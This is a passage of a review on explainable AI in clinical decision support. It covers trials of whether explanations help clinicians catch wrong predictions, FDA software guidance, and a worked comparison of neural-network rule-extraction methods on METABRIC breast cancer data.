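This also makes doctors' decisions harder to score. Many studies count accepting a wrong prediction as over-reliance. By that standard, a doctor who acts on the alert for all 80 patients with high lactate and low blood pressure over-relies on it 20 times, although nothing distinguished those 20 patients from the other 60 beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the doctor followed their own judgment or the model's according to which was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time.

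### Two conditions or twenty weights

In this hypothetical case, one screen shows the woman's doctor only the anchor, whose two conditions are lactate above 2.5 and systolic pressure below 100. Another screen lists twenty variables with a SHAP value for each.

If the doctor needs five seconds to find a value in the chart, checking the rule takes 10 seconds and checking the list takes 100. Suppose the chart shows that the blood pressure cuff had slipped and that a second reading is 124 instead of 92. The doctor knows immediately that the rule no longer applies and that someone should rerun the model. The list shows how much blood pressure added to the score, but subtracting that amount doesn't give the new prediction, because SHAP divides the joint effect of blood pressure and lactate between them.

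The list does have an advantage. It would let the doctor notice a mistyped creatinine, which the rule doesn't mention.

Neither a two-condition rule nor a list of twenty feature weights verifies that a patient will deteriorate. But a hospital can check how often the rule has been right. For example, it might find that 60 of the last 80 patients who met both conditions deteriorated. A doctor can weigh that figure against the fact that the patient is sitting up and eating lunch. The hospital can't compile such a record for a list of twenty weights, because hardly any two patients have the same list.

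### Trials with right and wrong answers

The best test of verifiability is to give clinicians some wrong predictions and see whether explanations help them notice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized trial that did this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

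Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One group of 231 saw only the predictions, while the other 226 also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, includes a smaller experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a highlighted image as well.

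| Task | Without AI | AI prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Breathing failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The predictions changed accuracy much more than the explanations did. In the breathing failure trial, the biased model lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations restored about two of those points. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a useful benefit is possible, but the explanations are very unlikely to have reversed the whole loss.

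Fok and Weld thought an explanation might work in this kind of case because the flaw was visible. The highlighted images showed that the biased model had learned to use features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs. To avoid this mistake, a clinician first had to understand why the model was using the bone, then ignore the prediction and read the X-ray without the model's help.

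The explanation raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, about seven more correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant. The explanation always came last, so some of that gain could come from seeing the same scan a third time.

### Being persuaded and being right

Trials that give doctors only correct advice can't distinguish an explanation that helps them think from one that only persuades them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, as it was in the interviews by Rahman and colleagues.

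A small calculation shows why this matters. For a yes-or-no decision, let doctors follow the advice with probability *a*, whether or not it is right. With advice that is right a share *p* of the time, their accuracy is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-a),$$

so raising *a* by 10 percentage points changes accuracy by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points. If all the advice is correct, that is a gain of 10 points. At 80% correct it is six points, and at 50% it is zero. A trial with only correct advice would therefore report an impressive gain in accuracy for an explanation that made doctors more obedient and no more discerning.

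Other trials have no agreed correct answer, so they measure influence on clinicians' decisions. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor handled 16 cases across four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, and an AI dose with a list of the most important variables.

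Seeing the AI's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice. With an explanation added, the shift was 85 ml an hour, and the drug dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore added no influence. Since nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the trial can't show whether the AI's influence was good.

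Doctors took about 80 seconds per case in every condition. Looking up twenty values at five seconds each would take 100 seconds, before making any decision. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have had no effect because the AI dose had already persuaded everyone it was going to persuade, or because doctors decided early on whether to use the explanations at all. Several doctors also commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense.

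Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 out of 5 and senior doctors rated it 2.0, but these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed advice that came with an explanation. Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) followed up their earlier study with *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, which recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases, some with unsafe advice. The physicians paid significantly more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but not appreciably more to any of the four kinds of accompanying explanation. They noticed that the dose looked wrong but did not study the explanation more closely to find out why. With 19 physicians,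 the study could have missed a small difference.

Interviews with heart specialists and their colleagues in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) suggest how doctors decide when to look further. Eight interviewees wanted more than one kind of explanation, and several treated SHAP as a quick first look. One would add counterfactuals or a rule "if it isn't immediately convincing". Looking further only when the first explanation is unconvincing is a sensible way to save time. But wrong predictions with plausible explanations then get the least scrutiny, and in the trials those are the ones doctors most need help with.

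Doctors may also struggle to catch wrong advice that has no explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

Giving doctors a false explanation is one way to test whether they use an explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the variables and their contributions, had experts confirm that the result made no clinical sense, and showed it to doctors beside the AI's insulin dose without warning them. If doctors did as well with the false explanation as with the real one, the real one would add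 little beyond reassurance. But this tests whether doctors notice a bad explanation of a dose, which is easier to arrange than testing whether a good explanation helps them catch a wrong dose.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Trials of explanations with clinicians usually rely on written cases. Two experiments outside medicine came closer to real work by asking professional fraud analysts to review real online purchases. They are not evidence about doctors, but the task is similar in that an explanation has to help where the model is least certain. The analysts review only purchases that the model rates as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent.

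In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three analysts the purchase data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method that divides a prediction among the variables. The analysts were most accurate but slowest with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding the explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

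Whether the explanations helped therefore depends on the comparison. They improved accuracy compared with showing the score alone, but not compared with showing no model output. Both the explanations and the score alone saved time compared with showing only the data. A hospital that compared explained predictions only with unexplained ones could conclude that explanations work and miss that its doctors were more accurate without the software.

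Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases, and changed several things:

- 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the merchant's real work, instead of an artificial 50%.
- Analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague.
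- The score for each decision depended on the money at stake. Accuracy counts a mistake about a $20 purchase the same as one about a $2,000 purchase, and treats blocking an honest customer as equal to letting a thief through.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, compared with 200 or 300 before.
- Two new conditions used random and irrelevant explanations.

With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions. The same analysts took part in both experiments, so the different conclusion is probably due more to the design than to the participants. Both experiments involved only a few analysts at one merchant, so neither is strong evidence about analysts in general.

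The design of a clinical study can make an explanation method look better than it is. If half the patients in a trial deteriorate, a method that makes doctors more alert will look better than it would on a ward where 12% do, because there will be fewer false alarms. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an early test of SHAP in which five anesthesiologists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with predictions and explanations than with no system, but nobody tested them with predictions alone, so the improvement may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

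### The legal test in the United States

In the US, a version of this criterion helps determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. Under the Cures Act, software is exempt if it does not analyze medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations.

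Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the current guidance, which is dated January 29, 2026 and made a minor correction to the January 6 version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the regulator reads the law. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for, identifying the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show information about the individual patient, including any data that are missing or look wrong.

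A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can meet the condition if it names the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches their criteria. Such a program is close to a readable rule. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails if doctors can't see which inputs it considered or which variables mattered most, even if its developers trained it on 100,000 cases. A SHAP list might show which variables mattered most, but it would not fill the other gaps, such as missing detail about the training and test data.

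In its guidance, the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, gets worse under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and so is software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. A program that predicts future heart problems from a few ordinary measurements can go unregulated, but the FDA intends to regulate it as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

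Covington notes that the 2026 revision moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A prediction for the next 48 hours could therefore count as time-critical or not. The invented woman's hospital should probably expect its software to be regulated, since it raises an alarm about a patient who may be in danger. In August 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, but that discussion paper concerns software that is already a device.

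Software that fails the test isn't banned, but its developer may have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which a black box can do. A doctor could check the two-condition rule in ten seconds, so by Fok and Weld's reasoning it is fairly easy to verify even in an emergency. The guidance would still treat an urgent alarm as a device, however good its explanation.

The test is also weaker than verifiability in one respect, because it covers only whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. Under the guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to find this out, but they don't have to show that professionals who review the basis catch more of the wrong recommendations. In the breathing failure trial, clinicians could see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, and many of them still followed it.

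## A worked comparison on breast cancer data

Few papers measure running time, number of rules, accuracy and fidelity for several methods on the same patients. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) does so on breast cancer data. Its results are outdated, because newer methods need about a tenth as many rules, but they are complete enough to try out all the criteria together, including expert-verified plausibility, which the paper leaves out.

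### Two tasks and five methods

The data come from METABRIC, a collection of records from 1,980 breast cancer patients. It includes the expression of many genes in each tumor, meaning how active each gene was. The team trained a neural network for each of two tasks:

- The receptor task is to predict from 1,000 genes whether the tumor cells carry estrogen receptors, which matters for deciding on hormone therapy. About 76% of the tumors do.
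- The tumor-type task is to predict from 1,004 genes whether a tumor is ductal or lobular, the two most common types under the microscope. Of about 1,700 patients, 91.3% have a ductal tumor.

Two of the five methods, C5.0 and PedC5.0, do not use the network's internals. C5.0 is a rule learner based on decision trees, trained here on the real outcomes. PedC5.0 is its surrogate version, trained on the network's predictions.

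The other three, ECLAIRE, DeepRED and REM-D, use the network's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps between the genes and the prediction. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the layer before. ECLAIRE is the 2021 paper's own method, and DeepRED dates from 2016. *REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) introduced REM-D.

### From hidden layers back to genes

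DeepRED and REM-D work backward from the prediction. They start with a rule such as "IF the output for lobular is above 0.5 THEN lobular". They then train a decision tree on the last hidden layer's activations to predict whether this condition holds, and replace the condition with the tree's rules. They repeat this for every condition, layer by layer, until the rules use only genes.

This term-wise substitution multiplies the number of rules. If a rule has two conditions, and the trees find $N_1$ replacements for one and $N_2$ for the other, the method has to combine them in every possible pair, which gives $N_1 \times N_2$ rules. With $z$ replacements for each of $y$ conditions, one rule becomes $z^y$ rules.

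The network has two hidden layers. If every tree gave five rules of three conditions, the condition on the output would become five rules about the second hidden layer. Each of those would become 5³ = 125 rules about the first hidden layer, or 625 in all, with nine conditions each. The last step would give 625 × 5⁹, or about 1.2 billion, rules about genes. The real numbers are far lower because C5.0 prunes its trees and REM-D deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions after every step. DeepRED merges its rules only at the end, which takes more memory.

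ECLAIRE replaces the whole IF part of a rule, called a clause, at once. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's output from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then marks which patients meet all the conditions and trains a single tree to predict this from the genes. Two rules with $N_1$ and $N_2$ replacements give $N_1 + N_2$ rules. In the invented example, two layers with five rules each and five replacements per rule give 50 rules.

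The worst-case running times differ in the same way. ECLAIRE's grows as $d N^3 m$ for *d* hidden layers, *N* patients and at most *m* genes or units per layer, so each extra layer adds the same amount to the bound. REM-D may have to train about $N^d$ trees, so each extra layer can multiply the work by the number of patients. ECLAIRE can also process the layers in parallel, and the team let it use up to six processor threads, so its measured times understate its total computation.

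### The results

Each figure is the mean over five folds, plus or minus the standard deviation. In each fold, the team held out a different fifth of the patients for testing. The version of DeepRED tested here uses C5.0 instead of its original, older tree learner.

Receptor task:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Fidelity (%) | Seconds | Memory (MB) | Rules | Average rule length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
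| C5.0 | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 87.4 ± 2.7 | | 20.3 ± 0.8 | 304 ± 89 | 17.6 ± 3.4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| PedC5.0 | 92.7 ± 0.9 | 91.0 ± 0.6 | 93.0 ± 1.2 | 20.9 ± 1.8 | 1,661 ± 2,711 | 21.8 ± 3.0 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| DeepRED | 92.0 ± 1.2 | 89.2 ± 3.0 | 92.3 ± 2.4 | 329 ± 174 | 13,262 ± 22,246 | 4,141 ± 8,023 | 5.5 ± 2.8 |
| REM-D | 91.9 ± 1.2 | 89.1 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 2.1 | 155 ± 773 | 7,346 ± 7,648 | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 5.4 ± 2.6 |
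| ECLAIRE | 94.1 ± 1.6 | 91.8 ± 2.5 | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 12.1 | 9,519 ± 5,311 | 48.4 ± 15.3 | 2.8 ± 0.2 |

Tumor-type task:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Fidelity (%) | Seconds | Memory (MB) | Rules | Average rule length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 89.7 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 8.5 | | 16.1 ± 0.6 | 292 ± 68 | 8.2 ± 5.4 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |
| PedC5.0 | 87.9 ± 0.9 | 72.5 ± 4.5 | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 17.2 ± 0.6 | 311 ± 84 | 12.8 ± 3.1 | 2.8 ± 0.3 |
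| DeepRED | 88.9 ± 4.3 | 73.6 ± 9.5 | 89.3 ± 4.6 | 523 ± 249 | 1,818 ± 881 | 599 ± 355 | 7.8 ± 2.5 |
| REM-D | 89.4 ± 3.3 | 74.5 ± 6.6 | 89.4 ± 2.7 | 129 ± 26 | 11,711 ± 76 | 71.4 ± 50.1 | 5.0 ± 2.0 |
| ECLAIRE | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 77.4 ± 3.7 | 89.4 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 5.7 | 4,754 ± 4,307 | 30.0 ± 12.4 | 2.5 ± 0.2 |

On the receptor task, REM-D produced a mean of 1,573 rules per fold, with a standard deviation almost twice the mean. With five folds, that is possible only if one fold produced nearly all the rules. For example, one fold with 7,400 rules and four with about 100 would give almost exactly these figures. Shams and colleagues ran REM-D on the same task and got between 14 and 182 rules per fold, with a median of 103. So probably no fold produced close to 1,573 rules.

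Shams and colleagues suspected that rule counts varied because some networks are harder to put into rules than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the substitution, because small differences between trees grow when the method multiplies their rules together. The second explanation is more convincing, since ECLAIRE's rule counts varied much less on the same task.

REM-D's reported running time of 155 ± 773 seconds must contain a misprint. Five non-negative running times with a mean of 155 seconds can't have a standard deviation above about 346 seconds.

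The comparison also slightly favors some methods. The main setting is the smallest number of patients that C5.0 may split into smaller groups. The team tried 14 values of this setting for C5.0, PedC5.0 and ECLAIRE but only three for the slower DeepRED and REM-D, and reported the results for whichever value did best on the test patients. All the scores are therefore a little too high, probably more so for the three faster methods.

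### Good scores that mean little

On the tumor-type task, C5.0 has the highest accuracy of the five methods, at 89.7%. But answering "ductal" for every patient would score 91.3%, which is higher than all five rule sets and the neural network (91.2%). A fidelity of 89.4% isn't clearly better than this baseline either, because by the error bound, always answering "ductal" could agree with the network on anywhere from about 82% to nearly all of the patients.

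The methods do differ in AUROC. The team appears to have computed the scores from yes-or-no predictions. If so, each score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and we can use it to estimate how many patients each method classified correctly. A test fold has about 339 patients, of whom 29 have a lobular tumor. ECLAIRE would find about 19 of the 29 and misclassify 27 ductal tumors as lobular, while C5.0 would find nine and misclassify 15. C5.0 is more accurate only because it predicts lobular tumors less often.

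The paper also gives an example of an empty rule set, from an artificial task called XOR. Each case has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither of those two numbers is informative without the other, so a tree learner that examines one variable at a time finds no useful split. C5.0 and PedC5.0 each produced one rule with no conditions, in under 0.2 seconds. They had the best results for time, memory, number of rules and rule length, but their accuracy was 52.6%. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules and had an accuracy of 91.8%.

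The paper's text is less reliable than its numbers on memory. According to the text, ECLAIRE used more memory than both REM-D and DeepRED on the METABRIC tasks. The numbers show that it used more than REM-D but less than DeepRED on the receptor task, and less than REM-D but more than DeepRED on the tumor-type task. The abstract also states that ECLAIRE uses "orders of magnitude" fewer computational resources. That is fair for running time on XOR, but on METABRIC ECLAIRE was only two to ten times faster.

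### Which methods survive

A hospital can narrow its choice of method without deciding which criterion matters most, because it has no reason to choose a method that is Pareto dominated. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which one solution dominates another if it is no worse on any criterion and strictly better on at least one.

On the receptor task, PedC5.0 dominates both REM-D and DeepRED on all seven criteria. These two methods were supposed to gain from looking inside the network, and a plain surrogate that ignored its inner workings was more faithful, faster and shorter. C5.0, PedC5.0 and ECLAIRE survive. (As an intrinsic model, C5.0 has no fidelity score, so comparisons with it rest on the other six criteria.)

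On the tumor-type task, none of the five methods is dominated by another. REM-D is undominated only because its accuracy is half a point higher than ECLAIRE's, and DeepRED only because it used less memory than ECLAIRE and was more accurate than PedC5.0. These are poor reasons to choose either method, since accuracy is misleading on this task and any current laptop has enough memory. Without accuracy and memory as criteria, ECLAIRE dominates both, leaving the same three methods as on the receptor task.

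Pareto dominance has two weaknesses. It treats half a point of accuracy as a real difference even when the standard deviation is three points. It also can't eliminate an empty explanation, because no other explanation is shorter or faster. On the tumor-type task, always answering "ductal" would not be eliminated, and it would dominate all five methods if the hospital looked only at accuracy, time, memory and size.

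### Putting a price on rules

To choose among the survivors, someone has to decide how much a criterion is worth. One way is to subtract a price for each rule, as in the rule-learning formula that Rudin describes:

$$\text{score} = \text{AUROC in points} - \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

On the tumor-type task, ECLAIRE scores highest with a penalty of less than about 0.28 points per rule, PedC5.0 with a penalty between 0.28 and 1.96, and C5.0 with a larger one. On the receptor task, the boundaries are 0.03 and 0.86. A hospital that deducts 0.1 points per rule would choose ECLAIRE for tumor type and PedC5.0 for receptors. Adding up ranks, as the Friedman test does, also sets a penalty for extra rules, but only implicitly.

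Thresholds are easier to explain to a committee, but they can change the winner abruptly. On the receptor task, a limit of 25 rules leaves C5.0 and PedC5.0, while a minimum fidelity of 94% leaves only ECLAIRE. On the tumor-type task, the same minimum excludes every method, because none reaches 90%. A committee that sets its thresholds after seeing the receptor results can choose C5.0, PedC5.0 or ECLAIRE.

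The hospital also has to decide whether to keep the network once it has the rules. On the receptor task, the network was 97.9% accurate and ECLAIRE's rules agreed with it on 94.7% of patients. By the error bound, the rules' accuracy had to lie between 92.6% and 96.8%, and it was 94.1%. The network and the rules disagreed on about 105 of the 1,980 patients, and the rules were right about only 15 of them.

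The 97.9% may be a copying error, since the paper gives the same accuracy and spread for a physics task, and Shams and colleagues measured 95.7% for a network of the same design. With their figure, the rules would be right about 37 of the 105. With either figure, replacing the network with the rules would make predictions less accurate.

### Rule extraction since 2021

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the decision trees with an optimization method that penalizes each rule and each condition during its search. It starts from a surrogate and adds a rule from a hidden layer only if the rule raises fidelity. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) looks for the few units in one layer that respond most strongly to one outcome, combines them into rules, and then translates those units into genes.

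The table compares them with ECLAIRE. All times come from Geng's team, which ran the methods on one computer.

| Task | Method | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Rules | Total conditions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor | ECLAIRE | 94.1 | 94.7 | 48.3 | 138 | 124 |
| Receptor | CGXplain | 92.4 | 94.7 | 5.9 | 22 | 463 |
| Receptor | NeuroLogic | 92.8 | 92.7 | 5.8 | about 21 | 6 |
| Tumor type | ECLAIRE | 88.9 | 89.4 | 30.0 | 75 | 175 |
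| Tumor type | CGXplain | 90.2 | 89.6 | 6.8 | 32 | 285 |
| Tumor type | NeuroLogic | 90.7 | 92.0 | 3.6 | about 10 | 2 |

CGXplain matched ECLAIRE's fidelity on the receptor task with an eighth as many rules. For tumor type, Geng and colleagues list the accuracy of a simpler version of CGXplain, so the 285 seconds may be that version's running time. ECLAIRE took two to three times as long on their computer as in the original paper.

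NeuroLogic's rules are shorter than CGXplain's, but the NeuroLogic paper overstates the difference. It reports an average rule length on tumor type of 2.7 for NeuroLogic and 27.8 for CGXplain. The 27.8 is the total number of conditions in CGXplain's rule set, which comes to about five per rule. The 2.7 can't be a total, because NeuroLogic produces 3.6 rules on average, and each would then have less than one condition.

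Neither newer paper reports AUROC, and no method in either one reaches the 91.3% accuracy of always answering "ductal". Their results therefore cannot show whether rule extraction has become any better at finding lobular tumors since 2021.

ECLAIRE's results may also be less stable than originally reported. In a comparison in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate in one fold and about 65% in another.

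NeuroRule breeds rule sets over many generations and keeps those that no other rule set Pareto-dominates on agreement with the network and number of conditions. On a different breast cancer data set, which describes cells seen under a microscope, this cut the rule set from about 39 conditions to 1.5 on average, with no change in accuracy (94.7%) on patients like those in the training data. Kodavanti and colleagues picked each run's final rule set by its accuracy on the same kind of test data, so this result is probably somewhat optimistic.

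### The missing criterion

No clinician judged the rules in any of these comparisons, so none of them includes expert-verified plausibility. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that practitioners find rule sets with fewer than 50 rules "easy to inspect and debug", but they didn't ask any practitioners. Shams and colleagues describe a median of 137 rules as easy for clinicians to audit. To show how experts could adjust the rules, they picked four genes at random and treated them as if an expert had marked them as important. Kodavanti and colleagues claim that short rule sets are easier to verify with experts, but they didn't test this.

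Both newer papers describe about 24% of the METABRIC tumors as estrogen-receptor positive, a small error that a clinician might have caught. According to Shams and colleagues, 1,506 of the 1,980 tumors are positive, so 24% is the share of negative tumors.

The cost of a check by experts is easy to estimate. The clinicians who judged rules about children on ventilators needed about 26 seconds a rule. For one expert and the receptor task, that gives:

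| Method | Rules | Computing time | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 17.6 | 20 seconds | 8 minutes |
| PedC5.0 | 21.8 | 21 seconds | 9 minutes |
| ECLAIRE | 48.4 | 1 minute | 21 minutes |
| REM-D | 1,573 | 2.6 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| DeepRED | 4,141 | 5.5 minutes | 30 hours |

ECLAIRE and REM-D differ by about a minute and a half in computing time and by 11 hours in reading time. A panel of 15 clinicians, like the one in Boston, would spend over five hours on ECLAIRE's rules. For these methods, the number of rules therefore matters far more than the running time. CGXplain is an exception, since its six rules take less than three minutes to read and nearly eight to compute, though computing time costs much less than an oncologist's time.

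The 11-hour reading time for REM-D is based on a mean rule count that one fold inflated. The roughly 100 rules from a typical run would take about 45 minutes to read, while the rules from that fold would take more than 50 hours. A hospital can't know how many rules it will get until it has run the method.

Twenty-six seconds may be far too little time to judge a rule about genes. Digitale and colleagues asked about oxygen settings and sedation, which intensive care staff deal with on every shift. The 40 features in the alarm system by Wang and colleagues all come from four vital signs, while a METABRIC rule can involve any of 1,000 genes. One of REM-D's rules predicts a ductal tumor if the gene CDH1 has a value above 0.4 and the gene OTUD6B has a value above 0.35. A breast cancer specialist may well know that CDH1 is typically less active in lobular tumors, but would probably have to look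 up OTUD6B. The thresholds don't help, because Shams and colleagues rescaled every gene's values to run from 0 to 1, and they concede that the absolute values may have no ready biological meaning. If looking up the genes took five minutes a rule, ECLAIRE's 48 rules would take four hours.

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the review times. REM-D's rules are nearly twice as long as ECLAIRE's, so the true gap in review time is probably wider than the table shows. But the same genes recur in many rules, so an expert would speed up after the first few dozen. Nobody has tested whether people can judge rules as carefully for 11 hours as for 20 minutes.

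Researchers have instead compared gene rules with published biology, which takes no clinician's time. Shams and colleagues found that CDH1 was the most common gene in the rules for tumor type. Close to 80% of the rules for lobular tumors that include CDH1 require it to be low, as the literature would predict, but they don't explain the other 20%. They had added CDH1 to the data because earlier research had linked it to the difference between the two tumor types, so they had reason to expect this result.

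*BIRDNet* (2026), which builds a neural network from if-then relations between genes, includes a similar check on METABRIC. For HER2-positive tumors, all five top rules pair genes from the stretch of chromosome 17 that these tumors are known to carry extra copies of. This kind of check can confirm only what is already published. The paper gives no independent biological validation for some of its rules about other cancers, and an expert's opinion would be most useful for those rules.
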